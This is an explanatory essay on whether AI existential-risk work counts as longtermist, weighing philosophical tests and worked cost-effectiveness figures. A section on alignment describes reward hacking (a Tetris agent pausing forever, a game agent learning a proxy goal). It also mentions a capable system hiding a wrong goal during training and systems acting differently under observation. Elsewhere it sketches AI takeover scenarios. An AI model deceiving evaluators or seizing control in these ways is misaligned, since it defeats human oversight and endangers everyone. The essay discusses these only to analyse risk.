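# Does work on existential risk from AI count as longtermist if it also helps people alive today?

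## Longtermism, existential risk and why AI is a disputed case

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its supporters hold that people living thousands or millions of years from now matter as much as we do, that there may be enormous numbers of them, and that our choices this century could determine whether they exist and how well they live. The best-known longtermist cause is reducing existential risk, roughly the risk that humanity permanently loses its future, and many people who work on it think most of that risk comes from artificial intelligence. People dispute whether the AI work counts as longtermist, because an AI catastrophe could also kill everyone alive now.

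### The word and its two strengths

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017 as a name for an ethical view. Until then, people who shared the concern mostly spoke of "x-risk reduction", which refers to work on a class of dangers. One of MacAskill's objections to that phrase bears directly on AI. Someone could care a great deal about existential risk without caring much about the distant future, if they thought that the danger this century was high and that we could do a lot about it. Someone else could care about the distant future but prefer to work on political institutions or moral values.

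MacAskill first used "longtermism" for the demanding claim that the long-run effects of our actions matter more than anything else about them. He later called that claim "strong longtermism" and kept "longtermism" for a weaker one. In a comment on Scott Alexander's essay *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), MacAskill explained that longtermists consider protecting future generations *a* key moral priority, while strong longtermists consider it *the* key priority. He prefers to promote the weaker claim, partly because he is more confident of it and partly because the two claims currently imply the same actions most of the time.

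Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define strong longtermism precisely in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They argue that in today's most important decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. "Best" here means best given the information available at the time of the decision. Their far future begins about a hundred years from now. In the dispute about AI, near-term concerns usually cover a shorter period than those hundred years, and include the interests of people and animals alive now or within the next few decades.

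### The argument from numbers

The best-known source of the argument is a thought experiment in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he supposed most people would disagree. Civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so extinction may prevent nearly all of human history. He expected two groups with little else in common to agree with him: classical utilitarians, because of the lost happiness, and people who care more about science, art and progress towards a just world, because the greatest achievements in these areas would lie ahead.

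Parfit seems to have been right about what most people think. Researchers later gave a group of British respondents a version of his thought experiment in which 80% of people die. According to The Psychologist, fewer than a quarter of them thought the step from 80% deaths to extinction was greater than the step from no catastrophe to 80% deaths.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds something like 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster has room for 10²³ people, and every second's delay in settling it loses over ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom, a philosopher, still concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of settling space sooner. Galaxies last for billions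 of years, so a delay of some decades loses a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so by this reasoning a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce existential risk by a single percentage point.

The expected number of future lives is large even without assuming that humanity settles the galaxy. Thornley gives a more modest calculation in a *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years the Earth has left, with ten billion lives in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so that future contains 10¹⁷ lives, and a 0.1% chance of it gives 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that, on this figure, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point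 is worth as much as saving a million people. They regard 10¹⁴ as a very cautious estimate and think any reasonable one is at least 10²⁴.

This calculation also depends on other premises. Future lives must be good on average and count as much as present ones. Economists often discount the future by something like 1.5% a year simply because it is later, and at that rate a life a thousand years away counts for less than a millionth of a life today. Our actions must also have lasting effects, but most effects seem to fade. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some conditions of the world are "persistent states", meaning that once the world enters one, it tends to stay there. Extinction is one example, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve twice. Rule by a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people in virtually every domain, could be another, because software can copy itself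 indefinitely and does not age. This explains much of the longtermist focus on extinction and AI, where action today might still make a difference in a million years.

A reader can accept all this and still object that the chance of success is too small. Thornley's example is spending $1 billion on AI alignment for a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, when the same money would almost certainly help many people now. Greaves and MacAskill count this among the most pressing objections to their view, and they answer it only tentatively.

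### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

People blur these terms in casual use. This matters for AI because the disasters the terms cover threaten living people to very different degrees.

Extinction risk is the risk that all humans die. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom imagined someone asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. The superintelligence turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

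Existential risk is broader than extinction risk. Bostrom's definition in the same paper covers any risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or would permanently and drastically reduce its potential. So an existential catastrophe can leave many people alive. In one of his cases, a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals, shaping the world to the group's own peculiar values. Greaves and MacAskill describe a dictator who uses AI police and an AI army to make rebellion impossible, then hands power to an AI successor with the same ideology. The population under such a regime might be vast, but humanity would have lost whatever better future it could have had.

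Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* points out that the word "permanently" excludes any disaster from which humanity recovers, even if the recovery takes many millennia. Shulman and Thornley use "global catastrophe" for something easier to count, an event that kills at least five billion people. Suppose an AI system beyond anyone's control shut down the electricity and transport on which food supplies depend, five billion people starved, and the survivors regained control and rebuilt over the next few centuries. That would be the worst event in history but not an existential catastrophe.

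Extinction in the near future would count as all of these. The permanent dictatorship might kill comparatively few people, in which case it would be only an existential catastrophe. An argument from the number of deaths therefore applies easily to extinction and global catastrophe but less easily to the dictatorship, though the people living under it would have other reasons to object.

### Why someone who discounts future people can still fear extinction

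Many readers don't consider it a loss if possible future people never exist. On a person-affecting view, we have reason to make people's lives go well, but adding happy people does not in itself make the world better. This view reverses Parfit's conclusion. In a world of eight billion people, the 99% war kills nearly eight billion, and going from 99% to 100% kills another 80 million. The greater difference is therefore between peace and the 99% war, as most people believe.

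Extinction is still terrible on a person-affecting view, because it happens to people. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that a sudden end would take an average of 40 years from each of the roughly six billion people then alive. That is 240 billion years of life, or 320 billion with today's population. He considered a loss of this size comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, which on this view makes existential risk a very important concern but not one that overrides all others. A total utilitarian, who adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, would put it before everything else.

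Concern for people alive today can also be a reason for less caution, because advanced AI might save them from dying of old age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what this implies if only existing people count. Let *x* be the probability that an immediate launch of superintelligence kills everybody. Without superintelligence, people have on average about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, around 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Launching then lengthens the average life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means the risk of annihilation must be below about 97%.

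The figure depends heavily on the rejuvenation. If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the acceptable risk would fall to one in three. The choice between now and never is also artificial. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research proceeds, his model often recommends a delay, typically of less than ten years. Someone who cares only about people alive today therefore has strong reason to want AI to be safe, but much less reason than a total utilitarian to wait a century for it.

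A person-affecting view does not rule out longtermism either. Its holders can still think we have reason not to create people whose lives would be miserable, even if we have no reason to create people because their lives would be happy. Thornley notes that guiding superintelligence towards the right values could prevent many bad lives in the far future, which someone with this view has good reason to want.

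### What the work consists of and who pays for it

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Shulman and Thornley explain that this is hard because developers train a system by scoring its outputs, and the score only approximates what they want. One system learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another was trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level, but it learned to head right instead, and kept doing so when researchers moved the coin. Such errors are harmless in games, but the fear is that a much more capable system could acquire a wrong goal in the same way, hide it by performing well in training, and act on it once nobody could stop it.

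Evaluation means testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, ideally before release. It can be unreliable, because researchers have already recorded systems that behave differently under observation to escape a penalty.

Governance covers laws, safety standards and agreements between companies or countries. Shulman and Thornley argue for it partly because competing developers may cut corners in a race. When several developers judge the same danger separately, the one that most underestimates it is also the most likely to go ahead, so the danger may remain even if most developers are careful.

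People prepare for disaster in case prevention fails. The main example is the refuge, a protected place from which survivors could help civilization recover. A refuge can hold only a small share of the people alive today, whereas alignment, evaluation and governance protect everyone if they work.

In 2026 AI companies fund much of the alignment research and testing themselves, governments fund public bodies that evaluate models, and philanthropic foundations support independent researchers and policy groups. The field used to be much smaller. Using figures from 2020, Greaves and MacAskill found only one major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus, Open Philanthropy, which spent under $30 million a year on these areas. They described the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind as small.

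### The puzzle

Companies that want to keep their products under control and governments that want to keep their citizens alive don't need an opinion about the distant future. Alexander based his essay on this point. He wrote that unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know if you are under about fifty, so it is odd to start the case for preventing it with descendants in the year 30,000. He thought longtermism and thoughtful short-termism rarely lead to different decisions in practice.

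MacAskill agreed with a large part of this. He replied that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophic risks even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he thought the agreement was fragile. If AI progress slowed and the danger to people alive today fell, those who had joined for their own safety might leave. Others might hear how much aligned AI could do for them and decide to speed it up. Bostrom's later calculation makes that worry harder to dismiss.

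One way to settle the question is to call work longtermist only if near-term concerns would not lead us to do it anyway. This is the test behind *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Alignment research is a hard case for any such rule. If it succeeds, the same work and money may protect both the eight billion people alive today and every generation after them, so it is unclear which benefit makes it worth doing.

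## The test: would we do it anyway for near-term reasons?

Yarrow Bouchard published the post behind the near-term test in December 2025. She had followed effective altruism since before it had a name. The movement tries to work out how people can do the most good with limited money and time. She complained that longtermists had spent eight years on books, papers and podcasts without coming up with one good new thing to do. She had already asked about this more briefly in *What novel, actionable advice does longtermism offer?* (2024). Others on the forum had noticed a shortage of new, practical ideas in a recent collection of academic essays on longtermism. According to *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find?*, the most likely explanation is that such books exist to make the subject respectable for young scholars.

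### Four conditions for a longtermist intervention

Bouchard was looking for an intervention that meets four conditions. Strong evidence and reasoning must support it. It must be novel, which for her means that someone associated with longtermism first proposed it after 2017 and explicitly connected it with that word. People must realistically be able to do it now or soon. The last condition, the near-term test, is that it must be "genuinely longtermist", meaning something that "we wouldn't want to do anyway based on neartermist concerns".

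She applied it to economic growth and moral progress, both of which longtermists have proposed promoting. Neither is novel, and so much effort already goes into them that she wasn't sure what more anyone could do. She also doubted that they are genuinely longtermist, because they start to pay off within our own lifetimes. She thought these near-term benefits were reason enough to pursue them "to nearly the maximum extent", which leaves longtermism with little to add. Her argument depends on that extent, because almost anything useful has some near-term benefit.

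One commenter doubted this in the case of moral progress. The treatment of animals improves so slowly that a person may see little change in a lifetime, yet small improvements over a thousand years could add up to a huge change. If so, most of the benefit comes too late to interest someone who cares only about the next few decades. Bouchard hoped for a transformation much sooner.

Bouchard allowed that space exploration, by contrast, might be both promising and genuinely longtermist, but thought the best policy for now is probably to postpone it. We would lose little by waiting a few decades, or even a century, compared with the length of the future, and we have poverty, pandemics and asteroids to deal with first. An intervention can therefore be longtermist even if nobody should do it yet.

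The same could be true of patient philanthropy, in which a foundation invests donations for a century or more before anyone spends them. Someone with only near-term concerns would seem to have little reason to want this. Bouchard's main objections are that such foundations would come to own between 40% and 100% of society's wealth within 500 years, and that the plan does not specify what the money is for. In a footnote, she asks whether banking money earmarked for longtermist interventions would itself be a longtermist intervention.

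She excluded existential risk only because the idea wasn't new. Parfit and Bostrom had connected extinction with the value of the far future long before 2017, and people in effective altruism already knew the topic well. Several commenters thought the cut-off made no sense, since people often coin a word for an idea that already exists. One told her that the many existential risk interventions were the answer to her question.

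The age of an idea doesn't affect whether near-term concerns support it. A vaccine invented tomorrow could be worth making purely for the sake of people alive today, while an old proposal might make sense only for the sake of people in the year 30,000. Bouchard's post therefore leaves open whether existential risk work is longtermist, and it does not discuss AI.

### AI comes up in the comments

A commenter asked whether people consider AI safety work longtermist, given that it has both short-term and long-term benefits, and suggested that the answer might depend on how pessimistic you are. If you expect AI to kill everyone soon, you would want the work done anyway for near-term reasons, so it would not meet the fourth condition.

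Bouchard replied with the example of someone who thinks that superhuman artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people at every kind of task, is 90% likely within thirty years. It would affect everyone alive when it arrives, including children born in the meantime. Longtermists might think the far future makes the matter even more important, but in practice, she wrote, non-longtermists who share the forecast are equally concerned. She ended by asking, without answering, whether the concern is really longtermist.

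Her argument requires more than the forecast of a 90% chance that AGI arrives. It also requires a substantial chance of catastrophe and some prospect that safety research would lower it. Somebody who expected AGI to be safe would have little reason to pay for that research. She offered no survey to support the claim that other people are equally concerned, and equal concern need not lead to equal spending. Two people may be just as frightened of AI while only one of them would give up a malaria programme to pay for alignment research.

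Another commenter reached a similar conclusion from longtermists' own beliefs. People who make longtermist arguments for working on AGI usually consider AGI fairly probable. If they are right, the commenter wrote, concern for people living today would be enough to justify their work. This is a good reply to anyone who holds those beliefs but says the case for the work depends on the far future. It is much weaker against someone who thinks the danger is far off or very unlikely.

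Bouchard is sceptical that AGI is near, and has written two series of posts about it. She also told commenters that nobody can properly estimate the benefits of alignment research. In her example, the first AGI happens to be friendly, but its developers make it dangerous by applying their alignment techniques. She thinks we have no way of knowing how likely that is. Asteroids are easier to assess, because an asteroid does not respond to what we do. Someone who agreed with her might reject AI safety work as unpromising before asking whose interests it serves. The near-term test matters more to people who think the work does at least some good.

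### What "anyway" could mean

Even if alignment research reduces the danger to people alive today, it isn't clear what "we would do it anyway" means. It could mean that we would do a little of the research, do as much as we do now, or put it ahead of everything else. Each of these would need a different amount of near-term benefit to justify it.

"Worth doing at all" is the easiest standard to meet, because it requires only that some effort be better than none for near-term reasons. Nearly all AI safety work would meet it if the work succeeded, but so would nearly everything else longtermists recommend. If meeting this standard stopped work from being longtermist, the word would apply only to projects with almost no value to anyone alive today, and few people use it that narrowly.

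Near-term reasons might justify some of this work without justifying it at its present scale. A government might want a hundred researchers testing AI systems for its citizens' sake but see no reason to pay for a thousand. In the comments on Bouchard's 2024 post, a user called KevinO suggested that a longtermist would want the risk of extinction to be much lower than common sense requires. Ben Millwood, another commenter, said that longtermism lowers how likely a danger must be before it is worth taking seriously, and that this used to be a bigger part of why people worked on existential risk. As their estimates of the risk rose, they needed longtermism less to justify the work. The same research can therefore stop being longtermist because people have become more worried about the risk.

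Bouchard largely accepted this. She thought that counting people in the distant future makes a practical difference only when the estimated risk is so low that including them changes the result of the calculation. She called this an important insight of limited use. A commenter on her later post added that longtermism makes people more willing to try unconventional approaches with little chance of success. If a proposal makes sense only when we count the benefits to enormous numbers of future people, near-term concerns would not lead us to fund it, even if they would lead us to fund other work on the same risk.

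"Worth putting first" is the most demanding standard, because it requires the work to be better on near-term grounds than every other use of the same money, including the best charities for people in poverty. Someone might think that the world needs AI safety researchers to protect people alive today, but fewer than longtermists want, and that the next dollar should go to preventing malaria. This person could truthfully answer either yes or no when asked whether we would do the work anyway for near-term reasons.

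People also disagree about who counts as near-term. In an April 2025 comment, Bouchard guessed that over 90% of people would agree, or nearly agree, with caring about everyone alive today and everyone born in the next hundred years. Millwood doubted that even "everyone alive today" would get 90%. Near-term concerns more often cover only the next few decades, and a longer period makes the work easier to justify on near-term grounds. But extinction next year would prevent the births expected after it, so someone with a person-affecting view would not count those lost lives as a harm. The children in Bouchard's AGI example are different, because they would already be alive when the system arrived.

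Another complication is that people often fail to act on their concerns. The forum post *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* argues, much as Alexander does, that at least some existential risks can be a top priority without longtermism. A commenter partly agreed, but thought that institutions with short-term aims currently do less about these risks than those aims would justify. If these institutions became more rational, the commenter thought, they would take the cheap opportunities, and longtermists would have to move on to stranger work that only they care about. Until then, near-term concerns may justify research that nobody with only near-term concerns is funding. Whether we "would do it anyway" therefore depends on whether the test is about what those concerns justify or what people actually do.

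### The reply that longtermism changes the ranking

The most developed answer to Bouchard came from a commenter who thought her standard was too demanding. The commenter argued that a cause can be longtermist even if it also does a lot for people alive today, as long as its long-term effects make it better than the other causes.

The commenter gave the example of someone who thinks that reducing biorisk, the danger from natural or engineered diseases, is the best thing to do because so many happy people could live in the future. If not for those future people, this person would say that an extra dollar does more good in global development, although biorisk work would still have significant near-term benefits and society should have somebody doing it. The commenter considered this person clearly a longtermist because the future changed their top priority, even though others were already working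 on biorisk and the argument about future people is decades old.

This reply takes "anyway" in the most demanding sense. It fits how people use longtermism when they have a fixed budget, since they must choose between causes that all do some good. In the comments on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, its author accepted a similar point, that longtermism can be unnecessary for existential risk work and still be relevant to it. For instance, it may affect how much a funder gives to preventing existential catastrophes compared with disasters from which humanity would recover.

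Bouchard partly conceded the point, writing that if a new idea implies we should double spending on asteroid defence, then doubling it counts as an intervention that comes from that idea. She then defended her position by appealing to novelty, because she thought all the good arguments for spending more predate the word "longtermism". That may be a fair complaint about how people advertised the word. But she had given up a strict version of the near-term test, on which asteroid defence could never be longtermist because we would do some of it anyway.

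A different commenter compared existential risk work to GLP-1 drugs, which researchers developed for type 2 diabetes. The drugs also cause weight loss, and *GLP-1 medications for weight loss* describes how this side effect led to interest in them as weight-loss drugs. The commenter argued that they are a promising treatment for obesity even though doctors already used them for diabetes, and that the discovery gave people a new reason to take them. In the same way, longtermism could give us a new reason to do work that people first proposed for other purposes.

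The comparison answers the complaint about novelty well, but it is less decisive about the near-term test. The new use matters most for patients who have obesity but not diabetes, who otherwise would have had no reason to take the drug. A patient with both conditions might have taken the same dose anyway. AI safety is more like the case of the patient with both conditions, since the research that protects future generations also protects us. The discovery would change that patient's treatment only if obesity required a higher dose than diabetes, just as longtermism might justify more safety research than near-term concerns would.

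### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of any real programme. Suppose that a programme of AI safety research costs $1 billion and lowers the risk of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that the extinction would come soon enough to kill nearly all of the 8 billion people now alive. In expectation the programme saves

8,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 80,000 people,

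at a cost of $1 billion ÷ 80,000 = $12,500 each. This leaves out every future generation.

Whether the programme counts as longtermist depends on the bar we set for near-term spending. A government that values preventing one death at $7 million would fund it for near-term reasons alone, since the benefit is 560 times the cost, so by the government's bar it isn't longtermist. A donor who knows of a charity that saves a life for about $5,000 would turn it down on near-term grounds, because the same $1 billion would save 200,000 people if the charity could use that much money equally well. The programme can therefore be longtermist by the donor's bar.

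A wide range of programmes would count as longtermist by one bar but not by the other. To meet the government's bar, a $1 billion programme has to save about 143 people, which means reducing extinction risk by about 1 in 56 million. To match the charity, it has to save 200,000 people, which means reducing the risk by 1 in 40,000. A programme that falls between the two is worth doing for near-term reasons by the government's bar but not by the charity's. The required reductions differ by a factor of 1,400, so two people could agree on everything about a programme's effects and still disagree about whether it is longtermist.

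The answer can also depend on whether we are judging all the spending or only the next part of it. Suppose someone has already spent $1 billion on the easiest research, which lowered the risk by 1 in 20,000. That saved 400,000 people in expectation, at $2,500 each, which beat the charity. The programme above is the next $1 billion, and it does not beat the charity. Together the two cost $2 billion and save 480,000 people, or about $4,170 each, which is still better than the charity's $5,000. A donor judging the whole $2 billion will therefore say that near-term concerns support it, but a donor deciding about the second billion should say that they don't, because the money would save more living people elsewhere.

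Counting future generations can then reverse the donor's choice. On the cautious figure of 100 trillion expected future lives that Greaves and MacAskill use, reducing existential risk by 1 in 100,000 is worth a billion future lives. If the charity's effects mostly fade, the programme now does far more good than the charity, but only because of its long-term effects. Choosing the programme is therefore longtermist in the sense used by the commenter who wrote about biorisk.

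If the programme lowered the risk by 1 in 10,000 instead, it would save 800,000 living people at $1,250 each and beat the charity even if we counted only people alive today. Counting future generations would add ten billion expected lives but wouldn't change the ranking. The commenter's rule is hard to apply here. The long-term effects don't decide the ranking, but they make up nearly all of the programme's value. Some philosophers classify options by the size of those effects instead.

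## A rival test: where does most of the value lie?

Philosophers usually compare an option's long-term effects with its short-term effects. On this approach, work can count as longtermist even if the short-term effects alone would have been reason enough to do it. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, writes the total value of an option as

V = S + L,

where S is the value of its short-term effects and L is the value of its long-term effects. He measures both in expectation, against a baseline such as doing nothing.

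### Longtermist options and swamping options

Thorstad calls an option longtermist if its expected long-term benefits (L) are near-best among the available options, which he suggests could mean at least 90% of the highest. A swamping option is one whose expected L is greater than the expected short-term benefits (S) of every option available with the same resources.

The $1 billion AI programme in the last section lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and saved 80,000 living people in expectation, so its S is 80,000 lives. Thorstad reports estimates of the expected number of future lives from about 10¹³ to 10⁵⁵. Even on the lowest estimate, L is 10¹³ ÷ 100,000, or 100 million lives. That is 1,250 times S and 500 times the 200,000 people the malaria charity could save with the same money, so the programme is a swamping option. It is also a longtermist option, unless some other use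 of the $1 billion would do appreciably more for the far future.

The figure of 1,250 is 10¹³ future lives divided by the 8 billion people alive today. The size of the risk reduction and the programme's cost both cancel out, so the more effective version of the programme, which beat the charity on near-term grounds, has the same ratio. If the charity is the benchmark, that version isn't longtermist by the near-term test, even though more than 99.9% of its value lies in the long term.

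The two tests give different results because the near-term test compares S with the bar, while Thorstad's test compares S with L. Suppose someone buys a house at a fair price, knowing that a painting worth thirty times as much hangs in the attic. The house was worth buying without the painting, but the painting accounts for nearly all of the purchase's value. The near-term test is more useful for finding out whether longtermism changes what we should do, and Thorstad's is more useful for finding out how much we would lose by leaving the work undone.

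### When the same option is best for both

An option can be near-best for the long term even if its long-term value doesn't swamp short-term value. According to the convergence thesis, the option that does the most good in the short term often comes close to doing the most good in the long term too. Thorstad's example is economic growth, which some people consider one of the best things to promote for both the short and the long term. If this were true in every case, longtermists and people concerned only with the near term could always agree on what to do.

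Thorstad concentrates on swamping because it is the more revisionary idea, since it usually means that the options we thought were best are not. He adds that most projects longtermists use as examples are not near-best in the short term, though he notes that Shulman and Thornley may disagree. Greaves and MacAskill are also wary of convergence. They allow that distributing bednets against malaria could turn out to be the best way to improve the far future, but think it unlikely and cite a warning about "surprising and suspicious convergence".

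AI work gives less cause for suspicion, because the same event would kill the people alive today and prevent the generations after them. That explains why the work would be good for both groups, but to be best for both, it would also have to do more for living people than the malaria charity does.

### What an asteroid survey shows about the size of L

The AI programme's L is greater than its own S if the expected number of future lives is more than 8 billion, and greater than the charity's S if that number is more than 20 billion. An estimate of 10¹³ future lives could therefore be nearly 500 times too high and the programme would still be a swamping option. But this calculation assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone.

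Thorstad's own example of a swamping option is the Space Guard Survey, which the US Congress funded to track dangerous asteroids. Since the 1990s it has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. He assumes that an asteroid of this size hits the Earth once in 6,000 centuries, that the survey can predict impacts for one century, and that an undetected impact has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. With 10¹³ future lives at stake, the expected loss is

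10¹³ × 1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1,670 lives,

and $70 million ÷ 1,670 is about $42,000 per life. Thorstad's preprint gives about $7, which is the result if we leave out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact.

The correction matters because $7 is far below the charity's $5,000 and $42,000 is far above it. The survey matches the charity only if we expect about 8 × 10¹³ future lives and detecting an asteroid always lets us prevent extinction. Greaves and MacAskill use different assumptions, based on asteroids more than ten kilometres wide, and get about $2,000 per life with 10¹⁴ future lives. So the survey may well have been a swamping option, but not on the lowest estimate of future lives.

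On that estimate, most of the survey's value may be short-term. With a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and 10¹³ future lives, the expected loss from each undetected impact is 10 million future lives. If a warning could also have saved a billion living people from the impact, S would be 100 times L. Work on AI risk would also have mostly short-term value if nearly all AI catastrophes left survivors who could rebuild. The ratio of 1,250 applies to work that prevents extinction, and it falls as more of the benefit comes from preventing lesser disasters.

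### Do the long-term effects survive scrutiny?

Thorstad argues that swamping options are rarer than longtermists suppose. One reason, which he calls rapid diminution, is that the probability of a long-term effect may fall so quickly as the effect gets larger that huge effects add almost nothing to the expected value. In his example, effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, so an effect of more than fifty lives has a probability below one in a million, and an astronomical effect is not worth considering.

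His evidence comes from research on how long historical events affect the places where they happened. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences between the most and least damaged areas in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. In a 2025 forum discussion, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, a user called trammell replied that a city can regain its old population and still remain ten years behind where it would have been.

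Thorstad accepts that preventing extinction could have lasting effects. He is more doubtful that philanthropists can do much about AI, because the industry is so large and well funded. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful, and lost their places on its board after a dispute in late 2023. This is a reason to think our programme would reduce the risk by less than 1 in 100,000. But a smaller reduction lowers both S and L. If the true figure were 1 in 100 million, S would be 80 lives and L would be 100,000. A donor should then prefer the charity, even though the programme's value would still be almost entirely long-term.

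Thorstad's next reason is washing out, in which possible good and bad effects cancel. The Roman sack of Carthage changed the course of Western civilization, but even now it is hard to know whether the change was for the better. He suggests starting with no view about whether an action's long-term effects are good or bad, and moving away from that only as far as the evidence is reliable. On one model he mentions, we should multiply a forecast by

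D = 1 / (1 + σ²ₑ/σ²ᵤ),

where σ²ₑ is the variance of the forecast's error and σ²ᵤ is the variance of the effects we thought possible beforehand. If the error variance is 99 times the other, D is 1/100, and a forecast of 100 million lives should count as one million. It would have to be 499 times as large to bring L down to the charity's 200,000.

Work on AI risk could backfire. Thorstad points out that the money for OpenAI may have helped build a company that will develop dangerous systems, and that lobbying for chip export controls may have worsened relations between the United States and China. But these mistakes would endanger living people too, so they also reduce S. To reduce L alone, we need a doubt that applies only to the long term, such as whether a longer human future would be good.

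Thorstad also argues that a swamping option is useless if we don't know about it. Treating seventeen particular children for blindness on the right days might greatly improve the course of history, but a donor with $5,000 can't identify those children and in practice chooses between half a dozen charities. Longtermists think they have found good options in AI safety, while their critics doubt both the danger and the remedies. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we could pay for research to find better options, or save the money until somebody finds them.

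Trammell's main reply was that one good option is enough. If giving to asteroid monitoring does more good in the long term than the best charity does in the short term, then every decision about where to donate has a swamping option, even if most other projects do badly. The logic is correct, but the cost-effectiveness of asteroid monitoring depends heavily on the assumed number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that finding the remaining asteroids more than ten kilometres wide would cost up to $1.2 billion. That works out at roughly $330 per life if there are 10¹⁸ future lives, but more than $3 million if there are 10¹⁴.

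AI safety spending does much better on their estimates. They think $1 billion of well-targeted spending would lower existential risk by at least 1 in 100,000, as our programme does, so even with 10¹⁴ future lives it would save at least one life per dollar. But they acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how cost-effective AI safety work is. Asteroid monitoring therefore has good evidence behind it but beats the charity only if the future is very large, while AI safety work could beat the charity with a smaller future but has weak evidence. Other people in the discussion objected that most longtermists don't want to fund asteroid monitoring. Trammell answered that the argument was not a defence of AI work.

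### Later catastrophes

Preventing extinction this century saves later generations only if nothing else kills humanity first. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, examines this with a model in which every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r.

An existential risk of 20% per century makes the future worth only four centuries like ours, while a risk of 0.1% makes it worth nearly a thousand.

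In the model, halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. The larger cut prevents more expected deaths, but humanity is also likely to die out sooner afterwards, and the two effects cancel. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*, which can never exceed the value of one century. A cut of a given number of percentage points, however, is worth less to someone who thinks the risk is high in every century. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in all centuries, starting from 20%, is worth only five-ninths as much as the present century.

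This greatly affects the AI programme. If each century has ten billion lives, 10¹³ lives would take a thousand centuries, which requires a constant risk of about 0.1% per century. Thorstad notes that many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, lowering it once by 1 in 100,000 would save 500,000 lives in expectation, with 100,000 in this century and 400,000 in later ones. L would then be four times S, rather than 1,250 times, and only twice what the charity achieves.

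Even so, most of the value in this model would be long-term whenever the risk is below 50% per century, because the ratio of L to S is (1 − r)/r. Thorstad's argument is strong against its target, the claim that reducing existential risk has *astronomical* value, but it gives much less support to the view that most of the value of AI work lies in the present.

A smaller population could change this. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that standard demographic models give a significant chance of a population well below one billion. If later centuries had only a billion lives each and the risk stayed at 20%, L would be 40,000 lives and S would be 100,000. A commenter in the forum discussion doubted that low fertility would last, because people who want more children would leave more descendants. The commenter also thought that many people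 might want to create vast numbers of digital minds.

### The time of perils

Longtermists can answer that the risk won't stay at 20%. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is in unusual danger because it has acquired powerful technology but hasn't yet learned to manage it. The hypothesis holds that if we survive the next few centuries, the risk will fall very low. If that's right, preventing extinction now would be worth far more, because it would help us reach the safe period.

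We can recalculate the value of the AI programme with Thorstad's formula for this case. The table shows the expected number of lives saved, including the 100,000 in this century, assuming a 20% risk per century during the time of perils and ten billion lives in every century.

| Length of the time of perils | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
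| 2 centuries | 8 million | 80 million | 800 million |
| 10 centuries | 1.8 million | 14 million | 135 million |
| 50 centuries | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

The length of the perilous period matters so much because humanity has to survive all of it. If the risk is 20% per century, the chance of surviving two centuries is 64%, but the chance of surviving fifty is about 1 in 70,000. With a period that long, it hardly matters how safe we would be afterwards.

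Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. The technology that makes this century dangerous will keep improving, so the risk might just as well rise. Some people hope that humanity will become wiser or more united. He replies that some countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so a world government would care about at most twenty times as many people as their governments do now, which is too small a change to make the risk thousands of times lower. He takes more seriously an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety because they have more to lose. But in that model the danger comes from consumption, while the risk from AI comes mainly from new technology.

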